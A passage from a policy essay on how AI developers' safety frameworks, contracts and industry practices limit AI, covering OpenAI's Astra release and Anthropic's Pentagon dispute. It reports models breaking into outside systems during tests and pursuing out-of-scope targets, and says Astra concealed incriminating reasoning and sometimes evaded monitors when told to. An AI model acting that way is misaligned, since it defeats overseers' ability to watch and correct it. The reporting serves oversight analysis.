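| 18 August | Said it would revise the framework; some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
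| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) added that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. OpenAI acted the day after its staff reached their conclusion, which suggests that having a threshold made a difference. The company might still have acted without the framework, since its models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but Astra took no part in that break-in.

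Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, a model that may be Critical should count as Critical, so all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August unless OpenAI had already specified a suitable standard, but some work continued. On a lenient reading, the halt applied only once OpenAI had established that Astra was Critical, and by then the safeguards were ready. Another passage requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI did add those.

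The lenient reading fits the wording well enough that calling this a breach would be unfair. It also shows how little the rule required. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards, and OpenAI both writes the specification and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already argued that the document mostly doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

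OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the remaining attempts would still fail, because OpenAI has other defences, such as filters and account suspensions. But OpenAI's framework contains no figure that would let an outsider judge whether 91.5% is enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

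The evidence about Astra acting on its own was also mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra may therefore need monitoring less than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but monitoring is also less likely to catch it misbehaving.

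OpenAI released the model in tiers. Most customers received a version with stricter refusals and monitors that can stop an agent mid-task. In ChatGPT, users may have to review a paused action before the agent continues, but when a program calls the model directly, the task stops. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face more refusals. Only a small group of testers initially received the most advanced hacking features, with wider access for defenders to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

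These limits went against OpenAI's commercial interest. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so it was withholding features from customers it badly wanted. The same interest gave it a reason to release the model quickly, and only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. That may have been enough time, because work on the safeguards had begun earlier, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account.

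### How OpenAI's approach changed afterwards

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before reaching Critical, but the update was still unfinished when the company reached that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra.

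The direction of OpenAI's change is clearer than its wording. In August, OpenAI said it wanted to combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, follows that order, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further safeguards for customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

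This relies less on thresholds and more on controls that run all the time. That makes sense, because most of the pauses in 2026 followed an incident or a flaw in training, and only the Astra pause followed a threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), thezvi objected that the framework dealt only with specific, measurable threats named in advance. An agent that breaks into another company to complete a test causes far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is still a good reason to stop.

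However, constant controls are harder for outsiders to check. When a model reaches a capability threshold, outsiders can ask whether the company did what it said it would. With monitoring, they have no such occasion unless the company discloses the results.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Two cases are too few to show how often developers keep their word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and looked for public evidence that the company had met it. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

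A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The low scores are better evidence of secrecy than of broken promises. The difference matters little to anyone relying on the promise, because they can't tell an unverifiable safeguard from a missing one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes a broader approach in its *AI Safety Index*, in which independent experts grade companies on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while none of the other five companies did better than a D. The grades measure companies against the reviewers' standards, so a company could keep every promise and still do badly because it promised little. The grades also predate RSP 3.0 and Astra.

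Neither method works well when a promise changes. If a researcher had scored Anthropic in March 2026 against the policy then in force, dropping its promise to pause would not have lowered its score.

### Does a limit bind if its author can change it?

A manager at the wholesaler who releases €800 without the clerk's approval breaks the company's €500 rule. If the manager raises the threshold to €1,000 earlier that day, the release breaks no rule, but the wholesaler's money is equally exposed. Anthropic likewise changed its rule in February rather than breaking it, although it was not known to have a model waiting that the old rule would have stopped.

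Rewriting a rule openly is still better than breaking it quietly, because it tells customers, employees and regulators what to expect and gives critics a specific text to criticize. That publicity also gives an amendable limit its force. Suppose weakening a promise costs a developer the equivalent of $300 million in lost trust. The developer will keep the promise if compliance costs $100 million and rewrite it if compliance costs $2 billion. It will therefore keep its limits in ordinary cases but weaken them in expensive ones, including the long pauses that the frameworks were supposed to guarantee.

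A developer could make its promises harder to change without waiting for a law, for example by stating that any weakening takes effect only 90 days after publication. Under that policy, OpenAI could not have loosened a rule for Astra between the first warning and the release, but it could still have tightened one immediately. Outsiders could also check compliance. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began independent assessments of the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in November. They may be able to say whether OpenAI followed its rules, which is useful even if they cannot stop it from changing them.

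Companies have responded to laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks by writing a second framework for legal compliance. Anthropic has one, and OpenAI published its own in May 2026. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for practices that go beyond the law. The more ambitious promises may therefore sit in the document with less legal force, so these laws may not ensure that developers keep them.

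The second document is sometimes the stronger one. The contents of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* list risk tiers for loss of control and for harmful manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI's voluntary framework set no threshold for loss of control and removed persuasion, a category close to harmful manipulation. Legal duties appear to have led OpenAI to restore categories it had dropped when it was free to choose.

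A limit shared by several companies would be harder for any one of them to rewrite. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the idea as an agreement among developers, with safeguards required before each step up. The agreement would keep the if-then form, but competitors, who had been a reason to depart from such rules, would now be parties to it. It would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, if the developers least inclined to pause also signed.

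## How do purchasing rules pass limits on, and what if a customer refuses them?

A developer can rewrite its own policy at any time, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. Purchasing rules can therefore be firmer than published promises, and they can bind one company to another's limit. If a software firm built the wholesaler's payment agent on a developer's model, the wholesaler can write its €500 threshold into its contract with the software firm, and the developer can forbid certain uses in its terms for supplying the model.

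These limits are usually compatible because they cover different things. When they conflict, one side has to concede or end the deal. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense each refused to concede over two uses of Claude, and the department went much further than ending the deal.

### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer often starts with a questionnaire. The wholesaler might ask which actions the agent can take without approval, which model it runs on and who can stop it. The answers describe the product on the day the seller fills in the form, so the wholesaler should make them part of the contract if it wants to rely on them later. It could also add clauses such as these:

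- **Human approval:** the agent must hold any payment above €500 for a clerk, and the seller may not remove this step in an update.
- **Logging:** the agent must record each payment, the invoice behind it and the person who approved it, in a form the wholesaler can read.
- **Model changes:** the seller must give thirty days' notice before it moves the agent to a different model.
- **Switching off:** the wholesaler may stop the agent at any time, without the seller's help or permission.

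Buyers can easily forget to require notice of model changes. A record of 600 payments without an error is good evidence about the model that made them, but if the software firm replaces that model overnight, the wholesaler is relying on a record that belongs to the old one. With thirty days' notice, the wholesaler could first test the new model on last month's invoices.

The Department of Defense has a stronger version of this protection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Once they have installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

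Public bodies in the EU can start from voluntary model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. These save a small town from drafting its own, but someone still has to decide which of the AI's actions need approval. Private buyers make such decisions too, as MSD did for the agents built into its suppliers' software.

A certificate can replace some of the questions. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. This helps a wholesaler that can't afford to inspect its suppliers. But the certificate covers the supplier's management system, so a certified company could still sell an agent that pays every invoice unattended, as long as the company had assessed and documented the risk. The wholesaler would learn more from the autonomy certificate that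 Feng and colleagues propose, because it would cover the agent itself.

### Limits that sellers set

Sellers restrict their customers as well. According to the court's order, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Only the usage policy depends on customers keeping their promise to follow it, since the training and safeguards affect even those who have never read the terms.

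Anthropic relies much more on that promise with national security customers. Its government version, Claude Gov, has a monitor that records risk scores, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't see what the department types into the model. It would have had no technical means of noticing if the department had broken the usage policy.

A seller has more control when it can withhold access. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic described them in August 2026:

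1. Test the model in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before each evaluation.
2. Have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way around it.
4. State in every prompt which targets and actions the model may and may not touch.
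5. Run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies even if the sandbox is set up badly. In the July incidents, the model was told it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

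These practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. This is a sensible way to use a purchasing rule because the burden falls on the few organisations that handle the riskiest versions. Anthropic was developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. However, Anthropic's description doesn't include auditing the testers, so the company may not learn that one has skipped a check until something goes wrong.

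### When a clause changes behaviour

A clause works best when the other side expects a breach to be noticed and to be expensive. Suppose the software firm spends €30,000 a year maintaining the approval step, and a customer has a 20% chance of noticing if the firm lets it lapse. A penalty below €150,000 would not deter the firm, because the expected penalty would be less than the €30,000 it saves. If better logs or an audit raised the chance of detection to 40%, that threshold would fall to €75,000.

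A wholesaler that pays €12,000 a year for its agent is unlikely to get either figure into a contract and will probably have to accept the seller's standard terms, which often cap the seller's liability. A large hospital group or a government ministry can insist, and smaller customers may benefit if the seller then builds the feature into the product for everyone. Otherwise, the wholesaler's best protection may be outside the contract. For example, it could ask its bank to block any payment above €500 from the account the agent uses.

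Limits also weaken as they pass through a chain of suppliers. The wholesaler has a contract with the software firm but none with the developer. If the developer can withdraw a model at two weeks' notice, the software firm can't honour its promise of thirty days' notice. The same problem affects limits the developer sets. The Department of Defense used Claude through other companies' platforms, so Anthropic depended partly on those companies to pass on its usage policy.

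### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target and launches a strike by itself.

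In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction before it deployed Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. The replacement clause would let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes forms of it possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

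On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

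Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that needed a transition up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer emails from airlines.

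The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service that day. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

### Who should set military limits?

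The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses military AI but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in an institute statement that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same point in a post that MeriTalk quotes, saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

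The department also had a practical worry, because a commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know it will work. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. Even so, an officer might reasonably want to avoid having to call Anthropic about an exception during a war.

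Anthropic replied that it recognised the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said it was describing what its product could safely do, as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, because that objection should disappear if Claude becomes reliable enough. It works less well for surveillance, because part of Anthropic's complaint was that the law permits too much. That is a political judgment, and the department could fairly ask why a supplier should make it.

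A legal-use clause has a weakness too, because the government has considerable influence over what counts as lawful. It writes many of the policies that govern its own weapons and can change them without asking its suppliers. According to the radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that act without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would rarely have blocked anything the department planned, and the dispute was mostly about who would decide when a case was unclear or plans changed.

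The democratic argument shows that the department should be free to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but not that it may punish a supplier for refusing them. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic never claimed a right to keep the contract. The harder legal question was how far the department could go beyond taking its business elsewhere.

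### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The cases overlap but concern different legal powers.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
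|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and a designation under a law on national security systems | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
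| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Orders and designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Lin found that the government's conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Several agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access an installed model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

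The appeals court gave more weight to restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such episode, which looks fairly minor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The appeals judges still concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

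The 2018 law's definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to deny or disrupt its use. The last phrase could cover only hostile acts that resemble sabotage, or it could also cover a restriction that the seller discloses before the sale. The broader reading would put many suppliers at risk, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

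Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress had different threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what could make them a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the definition was central to her disagreement.

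Lin's reading of the evidence is more persuasive on motive, since officials tied the punishment to Anthropic's public statements when they announced it. The appeals court is more persuasive on reliability. A department that can't predict when a model will refuse has a good reason not to build it into a weapons system, whatever it thinks of the seller's press interviews. But that is a much weaker reason to call the seller a security threat than to buy another model.

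On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in the executive's favour. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision.

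### What refusing cost Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these figures, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to choose high ones. Lin's orders also prevented much of the damage it forecast.

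The appeals court gave less weight to the financial harm. In April it refused to suspend the department's designation, describing the danger as "relatively contained" and affecting a single company. Anthropic's investors seem to have agreed. By June they had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Dawn (2026), which also reports that the dispute was showing signs of easing in parts of the government. The valuation doesn't prove that the refusal cost Anthropic little, since demand for AI was growing quickly and the company might have been worth even more without the dispute.

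Uncertainty about the rules extended the damage beyond what the ban legally covered. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation before it would not stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They added that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. Yet after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports. For a contractor that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, losing Claude may matter less than avoiding a dispute about what the rules allow.

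The effect on Anthropic's reputation was mixed. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", which could frighten customers who depend on federal contracts. But retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting it. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain if Anthropic lost the business.

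### The terms that other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract should include the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" too, which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei was criticising a direct competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so his description is weak evidence of what the safety layer could do.

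The idea deserves more credit than he gave it. Anthropic's two limits were only written terms, and the company couldn't have detected a breach. A supplier that keeps some control over how its model responds can enforce a limit without relying on the customer's word. But the appeals court's reasoning makes this approach riskier, because the court treated restrictions built into Claude as part of the security problem. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use and then ships a model that refuses some of them could face the same accusation as Anthropic.

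Hegseth said in February that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That gave the department a very strong bargaining position. A developer can impose a condition on a large customer if the customer needs its product or rival developers insist on the same condition. The department valued Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but evidently thought it could manage without them.

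### What federal buyers now demand

The Pentagon puts "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which conflicts with limits set by suppliers. For now, the appeals court has accepted that the department may exclude a supplier that refuses this term. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer that reads the ruling the same way may stop putting limits on military use into its contracts or avoid military customers altogether.

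These terms leave some limits on autonomy. The department must still obey the law, and its own policies can require a person to approve each strike. But the department can change those policies on its own, a weakness they share with a developer's safety framework. A limit in Anthropic's contract would have stayed in place until both sides agreed to remove it.

Federal buyers ask for stricter security than most private customers could. Anthropic had to pass a long vetting process and meet demanding cloud security standards, and the department tests each new model before using it. Federal purchasing can make suppliers more careful about who can access a model and when it changes, while giving them less say over what the customer does with it.

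Civilian agencies have newer terms in an AI contract clause that GSA issued ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause has a starting date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). When GSA consulted on a revised draft in the summer, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to its "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Those objections concern which models an agency may buy and how neutral their answers must be. They don't directly address how much an agent may do before a person approves it.

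The final clause includes some of the changes industry groups requested, although *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Even a buyer as large as the federal government may adjust its terms when many suppliers object together during a public consultation. Anthropic, by contrast, was negotiating alone, with a deadline three days away and a customer that had other suppliers ready.

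## Does one firm's restraint spread to other firms and into law?

Anthropic could have bargained harder with the Pentagon if rival suppliers had insisted on the same two limits. According to Hegseth, none of them had raised the concern, so in that case Anthropic's restraint did not spread. Safety frameworks have spread further. Anthropic published the first in 2023, at least eleven other companies published their own within two years, and California and New York then required large developers to have them.

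### How a practice gets from one firm to the next

One firm's restraint can spread most simply by imitation. A wholesaler that has just bought a payment agent has no record to judge it by. If it hears that another wholesaler lets its agent pay up to €500 without approval, it may adopt the same limit because a tried figure seems safer than a guess. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations copy one another most when they are unsure what works. But the first wholesaler may have chosen €500 because it was a round number, and if ten firms copy it, their agreement adds no evidence that the limit is a good one.

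Employees and customers can also reward a practice. A skilled engineer may prefer the more careful of two employers, and a hospital may buy from the supplier whose agent asks before it acts. Staff can also put pressure on several companies at once. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to make a future slowdown possible but did not ask for an immediate one.

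Outsiders who work with several firms can carry practices between them. METR, for example, has reviewed incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could recommend to one what worked at the other. Trade bodies share practices more formally. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

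All of these routes depend on firms that either want to learn or fear losing something. Courts and legislators can impose a practice on an indifferent firm, though usually years later.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that when a company shows that a careful practice is compatible with commercial success, competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes its rivals to match it. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. If the race to the top works, a careful company lowers the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own.

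Amodei's best evidence concerns recruitment. He writes that many of the people who joined Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in it.

This is a plausible mechanism because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and gives no count, and interest in a practice does not always lead to adoption. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI policy, likes the dynamic but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to work at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. A rival that believes them will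 overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The result may still be good, since the rival adopts the practice anyway, but the rival will probably drop the practice once it notices that recruits do not care.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic builds ever more capable models to influence its rivals, and this draws them into building more capable models as well as safer ones. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

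The disagreement is about whether a leading company reduces the danger from AI more by getting rivals to copy its safeguards than it adds by speeding up the race. Suppose the copied safeguards cut the danger by 20% and the faster race raises it by 30%. The danger would then be 4% higher overall (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If a company in second place got its rivals to cut the danger by only 15%, but raised it by only 10% through its smaller effect on the race, the danger would be 6.5% lower (0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935). Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate, and if he is right, copying them would do little to reduce the danger.

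Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The delay may have shaped Anthropic's culture, as he claims, but it does not help his case much, because OpenAI did not copy it and the race began without Anthropic.

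### How safety frameworks spread

Amodei offers a better example in the same interview. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, he says, the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. The dates support him only in part:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its own |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish one |
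| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives; Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish, and xAI releases a draft |

OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, but Meta took about seventeen. The clustering around the two summits suggests that governments did much to prompt these frameworks. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* makes the general point that similar frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the industry in 2023.

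These explanations are compatible. Governments could ask for a framework partly because Anthropic had shown them what one looked like, and the Seoul promise gave slower companies a deadline. Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of the documents more than whether companies wrote them.

The form of these frameworks was also the easiest part to copy. Twenty companies eventually made the Seoul promise, but METR counted only twelve with a published framework in 2025, and some of those frameworks committed the companies to very little. xAI's February 2025 draft covered only future models that were not yet in development. In its finished policy that August, one of the conditions for releasing a model was a lying rate below 50% on a test of honesty under pressure.

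Meta's 2025 framework had a different weakness. It reserved its strictest level for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might stay below that level because a competitor's product could already do the same damage. An outsider who only counted published frameworks would score Meta and xAI the same as Anthropic.

Exceptions spread too, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. A company that is unsure how cautious it can be without falling behind may copy a competitor's exceptions as readily as its safeguards.

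### Nine hours in September

The most striking case of apparent imitation took place on Saturday, 12 September 2026. At 10 a.m., in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. By 7 p.m., the heads of three rival developers had endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

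None of the endorsements contained a date or a number, so they are better judged by what each company did next. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column published on 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) surveyed where the leading companies stood eleven weeks later. The table combines their account with the companies' own announcements.

| Company | On 12 September | By early December |
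|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators | Evaluators at work; pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks; a 14-day wait before using some new models in AI research |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Musk had signed the White House accord |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Training paused for up to five weeks after an agent reached the internet; outside assessments begun; a proposal for shared limits on capability |
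| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis called the direction "correct" | Google had signed the accord; Hassabis had endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control |

Only Anthropic had accepted a long delay without an incident forcing it to. OpenAI's pause was longer than anything Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI had announced, but OpenAI would probably have needed to pause even if Amodei had never written his essay. VandeHei and Allen mention no delay at Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI does not appear among the companies that renewed their calls for limits on 30 November.

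That is weak evidence that the two companies did nothing, because developers sometimes slow down without telling anyone, as Anthropic did in the summer. The accord's signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and whether Google and SpaceXAI meet that deadline will be a better test.

Berkowitz suggests political pressure as a reason for the sudden agreement. Midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were pressing for action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced models. Publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the four chief executives could have said the same thing on the same day because they faced the same threat, without having persuaded one another.

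One practice from Amodei's essay did spread, and it is easier to trace than the general idea of slowing down. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators check whether it kept its safety commitments, much as government supervisors have long worked alongside bank staff. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops, and reports that OpenAI made the same commitment within four days.

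On 29 September the White House accord extended a weaker version to all six signatories. Mascellino describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended access to other people's systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently, and a committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

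An auditor who assesses controls may see much less than an evaluator with a badge and a laptop, so the practice became somewhat weaker as more companies adopted it. Still, it spread from one company to six in seventeen days. OpenAI had called for independent assessment requirements shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, so again it is hard to credit Anthropic alone, but the arrangement that spread was the one Amodei had described.

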